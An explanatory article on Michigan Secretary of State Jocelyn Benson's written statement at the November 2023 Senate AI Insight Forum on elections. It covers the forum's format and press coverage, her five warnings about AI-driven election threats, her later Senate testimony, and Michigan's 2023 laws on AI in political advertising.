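# Jocelyn Benson at the US Senate's AI Insight Forum on elections, November 2023

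## The closed-door forum of 8 November 2023 and how it was reported

On 8 November 2023 Jocelyn Benson, Michigan's secretary of state, took part in a closed-door US Senate session on artificial intelligence, elections and democracy. It was the fifth of nine AI Insight Forums, which Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, hosted between September and December 2023 with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. In a written statement for the forum, Benson named five ways AI could harm the running of elections and asked Congress and technology companies to act on them.

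In Michigan, as in many other US states, the secretary of state is the chief election officer and oversees voter registration, polling places and the count. Benson (2023), in *Written Statement from Michigan Secretary of State Jocelyn Benson*, described the job as covering 83 counties and 1,520 local jurisdictions in a battleground state, meaning one that either party can win. She had held the office since January 2019 and had earlier been dean of the law school at Wayne State University in Detroit. She oversaw the 2020 and 2024 elections and became nationally known for defending the 2020 result against Donald Trump and his allies (Associated Press, *Democrat Jocelyn Benson wins election for governor in Michigan*, 2026). She won the governorship in November 2026 by nearly 11 percentage points (The Mining Journal, *Jocelyn Benson beats John James in Michigan governor’s race*, 2026) and takes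 office on 1 January 2027 (CBS News, *Benson's team launches transition website for Michigan gubernatorial term*, 2026).

### Why Schumer held forums

Congress usually learns about a subject through committee hearings, where witnesses give opening statements and each senator then has five minutes for questions. In June 2023, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Schumer argued that hearings alone would not be enough for AI because the technology was changing too fast and Congress had little earlier legislation to build on. He warned that by the time senators had finished their five-minute turns on scattered topics, AI would have become something new (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*). He wanted developers, executives, scientists, workers, advocates and some sceptics to argue with each other around one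 table while the senators listened. Committees would still hold hearings and draft bills, so no bill could pass or fail at a forum.

The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, described the senators as moderators. They invited every senator and relevant staff, and more than 150 experts took part over the nine sessions. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reported that other senators and their staff could attend but could not ask questions. The hosts hoped the closed-door format would make people candid. It also left outsiders with little evidence of what was said, mostly Schumer's prepared remarks, the participants' written statements and what people chose to tell reporters afterwards.

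### Two hours and eighteen participants

The elections forum was scheduled for 10:30 to 12:30, with a sixth forum, on privacy and liability, to follow in the afternoon. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, divided the morning into two one-hour halves. He and Rounds would lead the first, on the risks AI posed to elections and to the health of democracy, and he and Young the second, on how AI might improve democratic institutions. Heinrich could not attend that morning.

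Gabby Miller kept a running record of the series for the online publication Tech Policy Press. Her *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023) lists eleven other senators who attended at least part of one of the day's two forums. Ten were Democrats, and the other, Angus King of Maine, was an independent. Rounds and Young are therefore the only Republican senators on record at either session.

Eighteen people sat on the other side of the table:

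| Type | Participants |
|---|---|
| State officials | Jocelyn Benson (Michigan); Deidre Henderson (Utah) |
| Association of election officials | Amy Cohen (National Association of State Election Directors) |
| Technology companies | Matt Masterson (Microsoft); Neil Potts (Facebook); Dave Vorhaus (Google); Andy Parsons (Adobe) |
| Civil rights and voting groups | Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law); Melanie Campbell (National Coalition on Black Civic Participation); Yael Eisenstat (Anti-Defamation League); Lawrence Norden (Brennan Center for Justice) |
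| Think tanks and policy groups | Jennifer Huddleston (Cato Institute); Ari Cohn (TechFreedom); Kara Frederick (Heritage Foundation); Jessica Brandt (Brookings Institution); Ben Ginsberg (Hoover Institution) |
| University research | Alex Stamos (Stanford Internet Observatory) |
| Security consulting | Michael Chertoff (Chertoff Group, former secretary of homeland security) |

Benson and Henderson were the only state government officials listed as participants in any of the nine forums. Henderson is Utah's lieutenant governor, who runs the state's elections. Her letter to Schumer differs in tone from Benson's statement. She described how Utah's chief technology officer asked a chatbot about leaders of the state legislature and it invented one. Most of the letter concerns public trust in elections and what Utah had done to raise it, and she did not ask Congress for new laws.

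Cohen's association represents the state civil servants who administer elections, most of whom work under a secretary of state or a lieutenant governor. Cohen asked the senators to distinguish campaigns from elections, which discussions of AI tend to merge. Campaigns are about policy, candidates and who wins, while elections are about whether voters can take part, cast a ballot and trust the outcome. Under this distinction, political advertising belongs to campaigns. Benson made much the same distinction in her statement, leaving candidate impersonation and campaign advertising to other sessions and focusing on the problems of people who run elections.

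Schumer's opening remarks fell mostly on the campaign side of that line. He began with an Associated Press poll from the week before, in which a majority of Americans (nearly six in ten adults, by Miller's account) worried that AI would increase the spread of false and misleading information in the 2024 elections. He then argued that the harm had already begun, with deepfakes (audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do what they did not) reaching voters in the United States and abroad. His foreign example was Slovakia, which had voted a few weeks earlier, shortly after a faked recording of a party leader circulated. In the United States, he said, political advertisements had used AI-generated images and synthetic voices to show candidates in a bad light. He also said that uncensored chatbots had "already been deployed at a massive scale" to persuade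 individual voters. He named no case of this, which in June he had described only as a possibility.

Schumer pointed to two bipartisan bills on AI in political advertisements as remedies. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who chaired the Senate Rules Committee, which oversees federal elections, led both bills. Schumer added that more would have to follow and that Congress could not do all of it alone.

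Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, closed with four takeaways. First, unchecked AI posed serious risks to democracy and election integrity. Second, with early guardrails, AI could strengthen democratic institutions, educate voters and draw more people into civic life. Third, both parties, the administration, companies and civil society would have to build those guardrails together. Fourth, time was short, because 2024 would bring the first national elections since AI tools able to speed up "mis- and disinformation" had become widely available. Misinformation is false information spread with or without intent to deceive, and disinformation is false information spread with that intent. Schumer credited none of the four points to a particular participant, and they are general enough that nearly any participant could have made them.

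The Working Group's official summary is a little more specific but also omits names. Participants proposed watermarking AI-generated content, teaching voters how to check where content comes from, and using AI to help administer elections. Some thought that state and local contests with little media attention might be the biggest targets for AI disinformation. The summary gives no basis for crediting this remark to Benson, whose similar warning was about false claims aimed at particular precincts, which could target a single polling place even in a presidential election.

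### What is known of Benson's part

No transcript of the session has surfaced. The fullest evidence of Benson's part is her written statement, which Schumer's office published. She wrote it for the forum and ended it by looking forward to the discussion, so it shows what she wanted senators to read but not how much of it she said aloud. Two hours shared equally among 18 participants would have given each less than seven minutes, even without senators' opening remarks and questions.

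Benson's office issued a press release the same day, Michigan Secretary of State's *Secretary Benson calls for federal, state laws to protect elections* (2023). It lists five challenges that Benson "highlighted" at the forum: hyperlocal disinformation, misinformation aimed at language-minority voters, harassment of election workers, AI in voter purges, and cyber-attacks. The release is the only direct account of what she did there, and her own press staff wrote it. Its quotations add no independent evidence, because they match sentences in her written statement word for word, with the passages between them cut. The headline also mentions state laws, but Benson asked for none in the statement and addressed her requests to the Senate, Congress and the companies.

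The release opens with a larger claim, that Benson "represented the nation's secretaries of state." This is true in the narrow sense that she was the only participant with that title. But Henderson held the equivalent post in Utah. KSL's *Fear sells. Facts are boring* introduces her as the state's top elections official, and she wrote to Schumer as a state election official herself. The Working Group's list identifies Benson only as Michigan's secretary of state. Secretaries of state have a national association, but nothing in the forum's published papers suggests that it, or her counterparts elsewhere, chose her to speak for them. Cohen, however, opened her statement by naming the association she represented. Benson's own wording was more modest than her office's. She wrote that she was there for Michigan's voters, and called herself "a representative of the larger community of state election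 officials." That is a fair description of a chief election officer at such a meeting, and it allows that Henderson and Cohen represented that community too.

Several participants, including Hewitt, Huddleston and Eisenstat, talked to Miller afterwards, but none of the remarks Miller published described anything Benson had said. Her spoken views on the subject were reported from another event, the Aspen Cyber Summit in New York. According to The Record's *AI-generated disinformation a top concern for 2024 elections*, she asked her audience there to imagine false, AI-generated reports of long lines and calls for violence at a given precinct on election day. The example closely follows her written statement, which makes it plausible, but does not establish, that she raised the same point with the senators.

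### The press coverage

Reporters gave Benson very little space. The day before the forum, the Washington news site Axios ran a short preview that named her and Henderson as the state officials due to attend. Axios did not report what either planned to raise, though Huddleston had told the site by email that she would argue for light regulation.

The Washington Examiner's *Schumer artificial intelligence forums address elections and privacy* lists Benson last among five speakers. It drew mainly on Huddleston and on what Schumer and Klobuchar told reporters outside. Schumer said participants had discussed watermarking, which marks text or images as AI-generated, and penalties for people who use AI to do harm. Benson's written statement proposes stiffer penalties, but Schumer did not tell reporters who had raised the subject. Asked about timing, he stood by his promise of legislation within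 months.

Miller's account in Tech Policy Press is by far the most detailed, and Benson appears in it twice, once in the list of participants and once in a sentence noting that two state officials attended. The rest of the account covers civil rights, watermarking and the companies' promises. The part closest to Benson's subject is Hewitt's description of a 2020 scheme in which two activists made 85,000 robocalls, largely to Black Americans, warning that voting by mail would expose people to outstanding arrest warrants, debt collectors and compulsory vaccination. Hewitt told Miller that with AI, the same men could have picked their targets more precisely and cloned Hewitt's own voice to deliver the message. Huddleston answered this kind of argument by pointing out that existing law still applies when a bad actor uses a new tool.

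Miller recorded a dispute about watermarking that the Examiner did not report. With Adobe's Parsons in the room, Eisenstat brought up reporting that Adobe had sold AI-generated images of the Israel-Gaza conflict. Adobe had labelled the images as synthetic when it licensed them, but such a label does little once the images circulate. Cohen doubted that a watermark would help unless people without technical knowledge could read it.

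The day before the forum, Microsoft promised to help protect politicians against deepfakes and to promote authoritative election information in its Bing search engine. On the day of the forum, Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would require political advertisers on its platforms to disclose when they used AI to create or alter an ad. Klobuchar welcomed the pledges but insisted that voluntary steps could not replace law.

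The only Michigan account to surface came from an advocacy group, Michigan LCV (2023), which campaigns on conservation and voting. Its notice repeats the press release's line about the nation's secretaries of state almost word for word, but it also lists all five of Benson's challenges, which neither of the two Washington reports did. Those reports probably left them out because the day's news concerned advertisements, watermarks and bills about candidates, while Benson had written about polling places, voter rolls and election workers.

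The Examiner also described the main bill incorrectly. Its reporter wrote that the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would require disclaimers on political ads with AI-generated content, and named Klobuchar, Cory Booker and Josh Hawley as its sponsors. Miller and MeriTalk both described the bill as a ban on materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates, introduced by Klobuchar, Hawley, Chris Coons and Susan Collins. The Examiner seems to have confused it with the REAL Political Ads Act, a separate bill that would require disclaimers, which Klobuchar had introduced in May with Booker and Michael Bennet.

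The Examiner also reported that Klobuchar told reporters Microsoft, Meta and Google had all endorsed her legislation during the forum. Miller confirmed that Microsoft had endorsed the ban, but not that Meta or Google had. Klobuchar is the only source for those two, and because the article confuses a ban with a labelling rule, it is unclear which they endorsed. A company might well accept a labelling rule but resist a ban.

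## What Benson's written statement argued and asked for

Benson based her three-page statement on an early claim that the biggest threat to election security was false information designed to confuse voters about how voting works. She wrote that AI would "amplify and expand exponentially" this kind of deception, and she expected foreign and domestic actors to use it over the following year. She relied on the standing of her office to rank this threat above all others, citing no figures or research and describing no case in which anyone had used AI against an election. Just before making the claim, she reported that Michigan had broken turnout records in 2020 and 2022 and that audits consistently confirmed the accuracy of its procedures. If the count is that secure, an attacker may gain more by misleading voters than by tampering with ballots, though Benson did not draw that connection.

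Benson's only concession, made in a single sentence, was that AI might widen access to voting and improve security in the long term. She gave no example. *Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2023) listed several uses that election offices had already found for AI, such as filtering spam, making a first check of signatures on mail ballots and answering voters' basic questions.

### False claims about particular polling places

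The first challenge Benson described was hyperlocal disinformation, meaning false claims about voting that name a particular precinct, polling place or neighbourhood. In her example, one voter gets a text warning of long lines at his precinct, and another sees a social media post claiming that her polling place has moved because of flooding. Benson thought details such as the name of a voting site would make people more likely to believe the lie.

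To send such messages, someone has to know which polling place serves which precinct. Election offices publish this for free so that people can vote. The text message also requires a phone number matched to an address or precinct, which Benson did not discuss. Hewitt (2023), in *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt*, cited a 2013 Forbes article on data brokers to put the price of a targeted list of voters at as little as 8 cents a person. The post about flooding needs no phone numbers, only a way to reach people who live nearby.

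A mail merge, which drops a different name into each copy of the same letter, could already insert the polling place into each message. AI can also give every message its own wording and reason to stay at home. This makes a campaign harder to spot. *Written Statement of Alex Stamos* (2023) pointed out that investigators have often found influence operations by looking for repeated text. Norden added that image and video generators could fake evidence of the disaster, so the post might include a convincing picture of a flooded school.

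AI does little to reduce the cost of sending messages. According to Hewitt, the two men behind the 2020 robocalls paid a voice actor a few hundred dollars and sent all 85,000 calls for $1,000, or just over a cent each. A campaign with one script was already cheap. AI saves significant money when the sender wants a different message for each of several hundred precincts, which is the case Benson described.

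Benson asked the Senate to consider heavier punishment for the sender. Federal law already makes some kinds of interference with voting a crime, and she suggested treating the use of AI in those crimes as an aggravating factor or a reason for a longer sentence. This would not create a new crime, and prosecutors would first have to win a conviction under an existing law, which she did not name.

A likely candidate is section 241 of the federal criminal code, which forbids two or more people to conspire against someone's exercise of a legal right. The Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Mackey* (2025) showed the law's limits. Shortly before the 2016 election, Douglass Mackey posted images on Twitter falsely telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him of conspiracy, but the appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors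 had not proved that he agreed with anyone else to do it. Both sides accepted that posting the images alone would not have broken section 241.

Someone who invents a flood without accomplices would also fall outside that section, so there would be no conviction to which Benson's longer sentence could apply. AI makes this gap more serious because it reduces the need for accomplices. Stamos estimated that one person with free tools could now produce 100,000 pieces of English-language propaganda, which had once taken a team of 20 to 40.

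Norden instead asked Congress to make it an offence to knowingly spread false information about how, when or where to vote or register, with intent to keep people from voting. The flooding post fits this well, since it sends a voter to the wrong place. The text about long lines fits less well because it describes conditions at the right polling place, and prosecutors would have to prove that the sender knew the lines were short.

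### Section 230 and a company's own AI

Benson's other request under this heading concerned AI companies. Section 230, which Congress enacted in 1996, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts the false claim about flooding on Facebook, the user is legally responsible for it, not Facebook.

Section 230's protection ends when the service helps to create the content. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. In a case about Roommates.com, a court held that the site was protected for an open text box where users described the roommate they wanted, but not for search tools it had designed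 to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

Benson asked the Senate to ensure that technology companies were "under no illusion" that Section 230 protected them when their own AI models produced harmful content. She presented this as settled law, but seven weeks later the Congressional Research Service reported that courts had not decided the question. The argument against protection is that a chatbot composes new text and sometimes invents facts, which makes the company behind it a creator of the content. The argument for protection is that a chatbot responds to prompts with material drawn from other people's writing, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites, and courts have protected search engines.

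Both views came up at the forum on privacy and liability that afternoon. Miller reported that many participants thought Section 230 should not cover generative AI, while Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, compared the technology with search engines and favoured amending the law. The question was still open in 2026, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Generative AI and Section 230* described a "grey area" between content a user generates and content the company materially contributes to.

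Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already introduced a bill to settle the matter. Their No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would withhold the protection from claims involving generative AI. Benson did not mention the bill, which went further than she had. It would remove protection from any online service whose use of generative AI gave rise to the claim, even if the service had not built the model.

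Losing immunity does not make a company liable, however, because a plaintiff still has to show that the company broke some other law. If someone uses a chatbot to write the post about flooding, the post defames nobody, and it is unclear what a misled voter could sue the chatbot's maker for. Benson acknowledged that Facebook would keep its protection as the site that carried the post. Her request would matter more for a chatbot that gave voters false information directly, though the voter would still need a legal claim.

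### Translation and the platforms

The second challenge was disinformation aimed at voters who mainly use a language other than English. Benson argued that foreign influence operations once needed considerable resources to write credibly in several languages, but that large language models and multilingual speech models had made this easy. Fact-checkers would probably miss much of this disinformation.

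Stamos agreed that AI lowers the cost of propaganda most in languages that the propagandists do not speak natively. But the research he cited measured how persuasive AI-written propaganda was in English, so senators can learn little from it about propaganda in Spanish or Arabic in the United States. This kind of targeting also doesn't require AI. One of the images Mackey posted in 2016 gave the false text-to-vote instructions in Spanish.

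Benson wanted senators to insist on "unequivocal commitments" from technology companies that their platforms' safeguards worked equally well in every language. She also wanted senators to make Meta explain why its rules against voter suppression did not cover its messaging service, WhatsApp. The service is popular in many language-minority communities and lets users message hundreds of people at once.

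Potts (2023), writing for Meta in *Statement of Neil Potts*, reported that the company's reviewers and automated systems handled user reports in more than 70 languages and that its fact-checking partners rated content in more than 60. He also described a new Meta model that translates up to 100 languages as a tool for defenders. These figures show how many languages Meta covered, but Benson had asked how well the safeguards worked in each. Potts wrote about Facebook and Instagram and never mentioned WhatsApp. Part of the reason may be that WhatsApp encrypts messages, so Meta cannot read them as it reads Facebook posts, but a company can still limit forwarding or act on users' reports.

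Benson's demand for equal performance across languages would work better as a reason to improve tools in the weakest languages than as a condition for launching any tool. Eisenstat (2023), in *Written Statement*, recalled leading a team at Facebook that planned to scan political advertisements for false information about voting before the 2018 midterm elections. Senior managers rejected the plan, partly because the system would not "scale globally." Eisenstat argued that no single AI system could serve every election in every language. If a strict rule required tools to be equally effective in every language, a company could use the same excuse to withhold one that worked in only a few.

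### Threats to election workers

The third challenge Benson described was harassment. People who wanted to discredit election officials could use AI to produce threatening and inflammatory messages in bulk, confusing voters or even inciting violence. Local officials and poll workers, many of them volunteers, could not afford to protect themselves and their families, and intimidation was already driving good people out. She asked the Senate to consider stronger protections against intimidation, mass harassment and doxing (publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can harass them).

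Threats against election officials were a well-established problem before generative AI was in wide use. Cohen wrote that many officials were still dealing with threats from the 2020 election, three years earlier. The claim that AI would add much to the problem was a forecast, which Eisenstat shared. Norden described an attack that need not involve threats, in which someone floods an election office with records requests or phone calls that each seem to come from a different person. Laws against threats would not stop this.

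Benson did not say what the new protections should be, although her own state was working on some. A week before the forum, the Michigan House had passed a bill with graduated penalties for threatening election workers, which Benson's statement does not mention. Campbell (2023), in *Statement of Melanie L. Campbell*, cited the bill in recommending Michigan to the senators as a possible model.

### AI and the voter rolls

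The fourth challenge concerned the removal of names from voter rolls. Officials call this list maintenance, and critics call it a purge when it removes too many people; Benson used both terms. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 governs the process in Michigan and all but six other states. The Election Assistance Commission's *List Maintenance in the National Voter Registration Act* explains that the Act provides for keeping the rolls accurate and protects properly registered voters from mistaken removal. The U.S. Code requires any state programme for keeping the rolls current to be "uniform, nondiscriminatory" and to comply with the Voting Rights Act.

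Benson warned that a model trained on past voter list maintenance could repeat its biases. If officials had wrongly removed students more often than other voters because students move often, a model trained on those decisions would learn to flag records that looked like students', even if nobody intended it to. Benson named students, communities of colour and people without secure housing among those at risk. She did not report that any state had built such a system.

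Norden described a form of the danger that does not require a trained model. In 2022, activist groups challenged the registrations of tens of thousands of voters after comparing the rolls with other public records. Such matching is unreliable because addresses go out of date and clerks mistype entries. Norden expected AI to let such groups collect more data, match it automatically and fill in the challenge forms. The federal uniformity requirement applies to state programmes and not directly to private groups, so Norden asked state legislatures to limit the evidence challengers could use.

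Benson asked Congress to clarify by law how officials and others may use AI to remove voters from the rolls. She thought courts should not have to settle these disputes, especially in an election year. The Act's ban on discrimination already applies to a biased programme whether a clerk or a computer runs it, so her case for a new law depends on timing, because a voter who wins in court after election day has already missed the chance to vote in that election. But she left the content of the law open, and a broad ban could also prohibit harmless uses, since some election offices already used machine learning to manage their lists.

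### Cyberattacks

The last challenge Benson raised was the security of state election systems. Attackers were using AI to find flaws in software and write better phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. They could also use it to spread ransomware, which locks a computer system until the owner pays. She feared a "catastrophic systems freeze" in a state that had not prepared. She wanted national resources for the defence because hostile governments could put theirs into an attack.

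Cohen was more worried about phishing than about most of the other challenges. Awkward English used to give phishing emails away, and AI removes that clue at almost no cost. Election offices are unusually exposed because voters send them important documents as attachments, so staff cannot refuse to open them. Benson asked for renewed federal investment without naming an amount or a programme. Norden did name places to put the money, including state "cyber navigator" programmes, which give local offices technical help, and more advisers at the federal cybersecurity agency.

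### Whether the threat was new and existing law enough

Cohen doubted that AI had created any new risk to elections. She wrote that false information about voting is as old as American elections, and that officials had long dealt with messages telling Democrats to vote on Tuesday and Republicans on Wednesday. Chertoff (2023), in *AI Forum statement by Michael Chertoff*, similarly described earlier election interference as "bad but not new," citing the 1800 contest between Adams and Jefferson as an example.

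This is less of a disagreement with Benson than it seems. She conceded that voter suppression was not new and based her case on volume and speed, while Cohen reported that all the election officials she had spoken to expected AI to make existing risks worse. The point still affects the remedy. If AI only makes an old lie easier to tell, Congress has reason to prohibit the lie whoever or whatever writes it, as Norden proposed, instead of adding a penalty for using AI.

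Cohen's doubt about timing was more damaging. She thought it unlikely that any policy could still affect the 2024 presidential election, then a year away. Benson had called for urgent action because of that election and ended with "Time is of the essence." A new criminal law or rule for voter rolls would have had to pass Congress and take effect within months. Pressure on companies could work faster, so Cohen's objection applies least to the requests that needed no legislation.

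Huddleston (2023), in *Statement of Jennifer Huddleston*, argued that existing law still applies and posed two questions for senators: whether the technology or a person using it caused the harm, and whether the law already covered what that person did. She also warned that the First Amendment protects political speech and that broad rules would catch harmless uses, such as translating election materials for people they had not reached before. Benson had treated cheap translation only as a danger. But most of Huddleston's warnings were about labels on AI-generated content, which Benson had not requested. A longer sentence for an existing crime even fits Huddleston's approach fairly well, although she might ask why a lie deserves more punishment when a machine has written it.

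Hewitt used the 2020 robocalls to argue that existing law was not enough. The callers had used postcodes to target historically Black areas. Campbell's coalition sued with help from Hewitt's organisation, and a federal court ordered the calls to stop. In March 2023, more than two years after the election, the court ruled that the calls had violated the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act, a civil rights law passed after the Civil War. Hewitt called redress after the fact "woefully insufficient" and asked Congress to make AI developers test their products for discrimination and take reasonable care that they are safe.

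The case is better evidence than anything in Benson's statement because it actually happened. It supports Huddleston's position as well as Hewitt's, since laws written long before generative AI covered the calls. Nobody used AI to make the calls, so the case cannot show how much worse AI would make such a scheme. It does show that a court can recognise voter intimidation but rule too late to help the people who received the calls. Benson's proposed sentencing rule would not have changed this, because it also applies after the harm is done, and a civil court does not sentence anyone.

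Henderson, of the Utah Office of the Lieutenant Governor, thought public trust was the scarcest thing in elections. She wrote that nothing frustrated her more than elected officials who cast doubt on elections without evidence, including elections they had won. None of Benson's five challenges deals with false claims by officeholders, who can make them without AI. Henderson credited a 2022 campaign of advertisements and open days at county clerks' offices with raising trust in Utah's elections by nearly 10 percent, though she cited no survey for the figure. Warnings about AI may undermine such efforts. Campbell, who wanted new laws, observed that even the threat of AI interference could weaken voters' confidence and their willingness to vote.

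### Which requests Congress could turn into law

Benson made seven requests. Two were specific enough for a lawyer to start drafting: a longer sentence for using AI in voting-rights crimes, and a rule that Section 230 does not protect a company's own AI output. The sentencing rule needed a list of the crimes it would apply to, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill already contained wording for the Section 230 rule.

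Benson asked for a law on AI and voter rolls but did not specify its terms. Congress would have had to decide, for example, whether officials could use a model to flag records for a clerk to check or could not use one at all. She asked senators only to "consider" how to protect election workers and pay for cyber defences, which Congress could do in many ways.

In her two remaining requests, Benson asked senators to press companies for equal safeguards across languages and an explanation about WhatsApp. This approach may have been reasonable, since Stamos thought private companies would have to take many of the steps needed to protect the 2024 election, and a senator could have put the WhatsApp question to Potts that morning. But Benson proposed no deadline, no test of whether the safeguards worked equally well and no penalty if a company refused to answer.

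## Deepfakes: from one sentence in the statement to a call for federal law

Deepfakes took up much of Schumer's opening remarks, but Benson gave them half a sentence in her written statement. She noted that earlier sessions had touched on "general challenges arising from deepfakes, candidate impersonation, and questions surrounding campaign advertising," then turned to her five problems for election administrators. She endorsed no bill on deepfakes, although a week earlier she had thanked the Michigan House for passing five bills on AI in campaign communications, in the Michigan Secretary of State's *Secretary Benson statement on House passage of legislation to improve election security* (2023).

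Benson seems to have said more in Washington than in her written statement. Three weeks after the forum, an Associated Press story in Newsday reported that on the same trip she had called on senators to pass the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill led by Klobuchar and Hawley to ban deceptive fakes of federal candidates. She had also encouraged senators to lobby for similar laws in their own states, which may explain why her office's headline mentioned state laws. It is unclear whether she made these appeals in the closed session or elsewhere. She told the AP that states also needed federal money to hire someone to deal with AI and to teach voters to spot deepfakes.

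### The cloned election official

Cohen also left political advertising to others, but she did discuss deepfakes. She pointed out that few people know what their local election official looks or sounds like, so a fake video of one giving false voting instructions could be hard to counter. AI-made video in 2023 still tended to have visible mistakes, such as the wrong number of fingers. Audio had no such obvious flaws, and false robocalls were already hard to trace because people who recognised one as false had rarely recorded it.

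Benson's main worry was how deepfakes would affect the advice that voters should get their information from election officials. Officials had been giving that advice since January 2020, when the National Association of Secretaries of State began its #TrustedInfo campaign. If a cloned official gives the wrong date or polling place, voters who follow the advice are the most likely to believe it. Benson relied on much the same advice, and in one talk that autumn she called trusted messengers "our best antidote to misinformation."

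A weak point in Cohen's argument is that if voters do not know an official's voice, a hired actor could fool them as easily as a clone could. Cloning helps a deceiver more when the official is well known, as Benson was in Michigan.

### What Benson said elsewhere in autumn 2023

That talk was a webinar for state and local officials, which the Council on Foreign Relations published as *Elections in the AI Era*. It took place either before the forum or within days of it, because Benson mentioned that the Senate Rules Committee had already held a hearing on AI and elections (27 September 2023) and that Michigan's bills were still before the legislature, which passed them in November.

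She wanted two kinds of law. One would require a disclaimer on any communication that involved AI, "whether it's deceptively used or not." The other would punish people who intentionally used AI to deceive voters about how or when to vote, or whether an election had been cancelled. A participant asked about an AI voice reading words a presidential candidate had written but never spoken. Benson thought the audio still needed a label, since a label informs voters without requiring a judgment about intent. Another participant worried that campaigns would treat small penalties as a cost of doing business and asked how high to set them. She had no answer, and asked anyone who had found the right level to let her know.

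By mid-November the legislature had passed the bills, and Benson began to describe them as protection Michigan already had. At the Aspen Cyber Summit, The Record reported, she presented them as part of the state's defence against AI disinformation. She did the same at Detroit City Council on 21 November. *Benson warns Detroit City Council of ‘deceitful tactics,’ AI interference* (Rahal, 2023) reports her saying that opponents of voting could use deepfakes to confuse people about what politicians were saying. She also warned again of false reports of long lines, closed polling stations and violence. Her office was setting up ten local committees, including one for Detroit, to help residents spot misinformation.

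### The testimony of March 2024

On 12 March 2024 Benson testified at a Senate Rules Committee hearing chaired by Klobuchar. *Testimony of Jocelyn Benson, Michigan Secretary of State* (Benson, 2024) reused long passages from the forum statement, including the text message about long lines and the post about flooding, though her requests had changed more than her examples.

| Subject | Forum statement, November 2023 | Testimony, March 2024 |
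|---|---|---|
| False claims about polling places | Consider longer sentences for using AI in voting-rights crimes | Same request, nearly the same words |
| Section 230 | No protection for a company's own AI output | Absent |
| Voters who use other languages | Equal safeguards in every language; Meta to explain its WhatsApp policy | Equal safeguards only |
| Election workers | Consider stronger protections | Same, plus a federal crime of threatening officials, with Michigan cases |
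| Voter rolls | A law on how officials and others may use AI | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | Federal investment | Same, plus more aggressive work by federal security agencies |
| Deepfakes | Set aside | Fake Biden robocall; pass the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act |

Benson gave no reason for the omissions. Others raised the subject of voter rolls at the hearing, according to the transcript, the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Administration of Upcoming Elections* (2024). Janai Nelson of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told senators that activists in Georgia were already using AI for mass challenges to registered voters. When Senator Mark Warner asked Benson about ERIC, a system states use to compare their voter rolls, she defended it but did not repeat her earlier warning about AI and purges.

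In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the primary. The call clearly prompted Benson's new material on deepfakes, giving her the real case she had lacked in November. She praised the Federal Communications Commission for banning robocalls with AI-generated voices and asked senators to go further. She reminded them that the bill would protect them as candidates by letting them have fakes taken down and sue for damages.

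In her spoken testimony Benson said, "I am not just talking about deepfakes," and returned to the long lines and the flood. The bill she wanted covered only fakes of federal candidates, so it would not have applied to either of those, or to Cohen's cloned official. Brian Kruse, who ran elections in Douglas County, Nebraska, raised that last danger at the same hearing, saying that someone could use AI to impersonate him and announce false polling places or deadlines.

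### Michigan's own laws

Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed Michigan's bills on 30 November 2023, and they took effect on 13 February 2024. The House had passed five, House Bills 5141 to 5145, but Public Citizen's *Michigan Becomes Fifth State to Regulate A.I. in Elections* counted only four as signed. The unsigned bill was probably House Bill 5142. The Senate Fiscal Agency (2023) described it as sentencing guidelines for a felony of repeatedly failing to label AI advertisements, and the legislature removed that felony before the main bill became law. House Bill 5143 defined AI, and House Bill 5145 set sentencing guidelines for the separate deepfake offence.

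House Bill 5141 became the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 263* (2023), which requires a label on paid political advertisements made wholly or substantially with AI. In a video with sound, the label must appear on screen for at least four seconds and also be read aloud. Recorded phone calls that urge people to vote for or against a candidate or ballot question need a similar notice. The fine is at most $250 for a first violation and $1,000 for each later one. Satire and parody are exempt, as are broadcasters paid to run an advertisement and websites with a written policy requiring labels.

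House Bill 5144, now Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 265* (2023), made some deepfakes a crime. The fake must be AI-made and convincing to a reasonable viewer or listener, and prosecutors must prove that the person who distributed it:

- knew it falsely represented someone;
- distributed it within 90 days before an election;
- intended it to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and that it was likely to do so;
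- intended it to change how people voted by making them think it was real, and that it was likely to do so.

There is no offence if the material has a clear disclaimer that it is manipulated. Otherwise, a first violation carries up to 90 days in jail, a $500 fine or both. A second violation within five years of a conviction is a felony, with up to five years in prison.

This is narrower than the crime Benson described in the webinar, because it covers a lie about when to vote only if the lie involves a fake of a person and is intended to hurt a candidate. Someone who cloned a county clerk's voice to announce the wrong polling hours could argue that they weren't targeting any particular candidate.

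The attorney general, the person depicted, an injured candidate or a group representing deceived voters can also ask a court to stop the distribution permanently. But the act forbids preliminary injunctions, which courts normally use to stop harm before a trial. If someone releases a fake two weeks before polling day, the election will probably be over before a judge can act.

### AI advertisements in 2026

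By 2026 Benson was running for governor and had become a regular subject of AI-made advertisements. Bridge Michigan reported that Aric Nesbitt, a Republican candidate who later withdrew, released three against her in June. In one, he drove a tractor through what looked like a Benson fundraiser. All three carried the required labels. Perry Johnson, another Republican, published a six-minute video in which he tackled his rival John James on a golf course and pulled off James's face to reveal Benson underneath.

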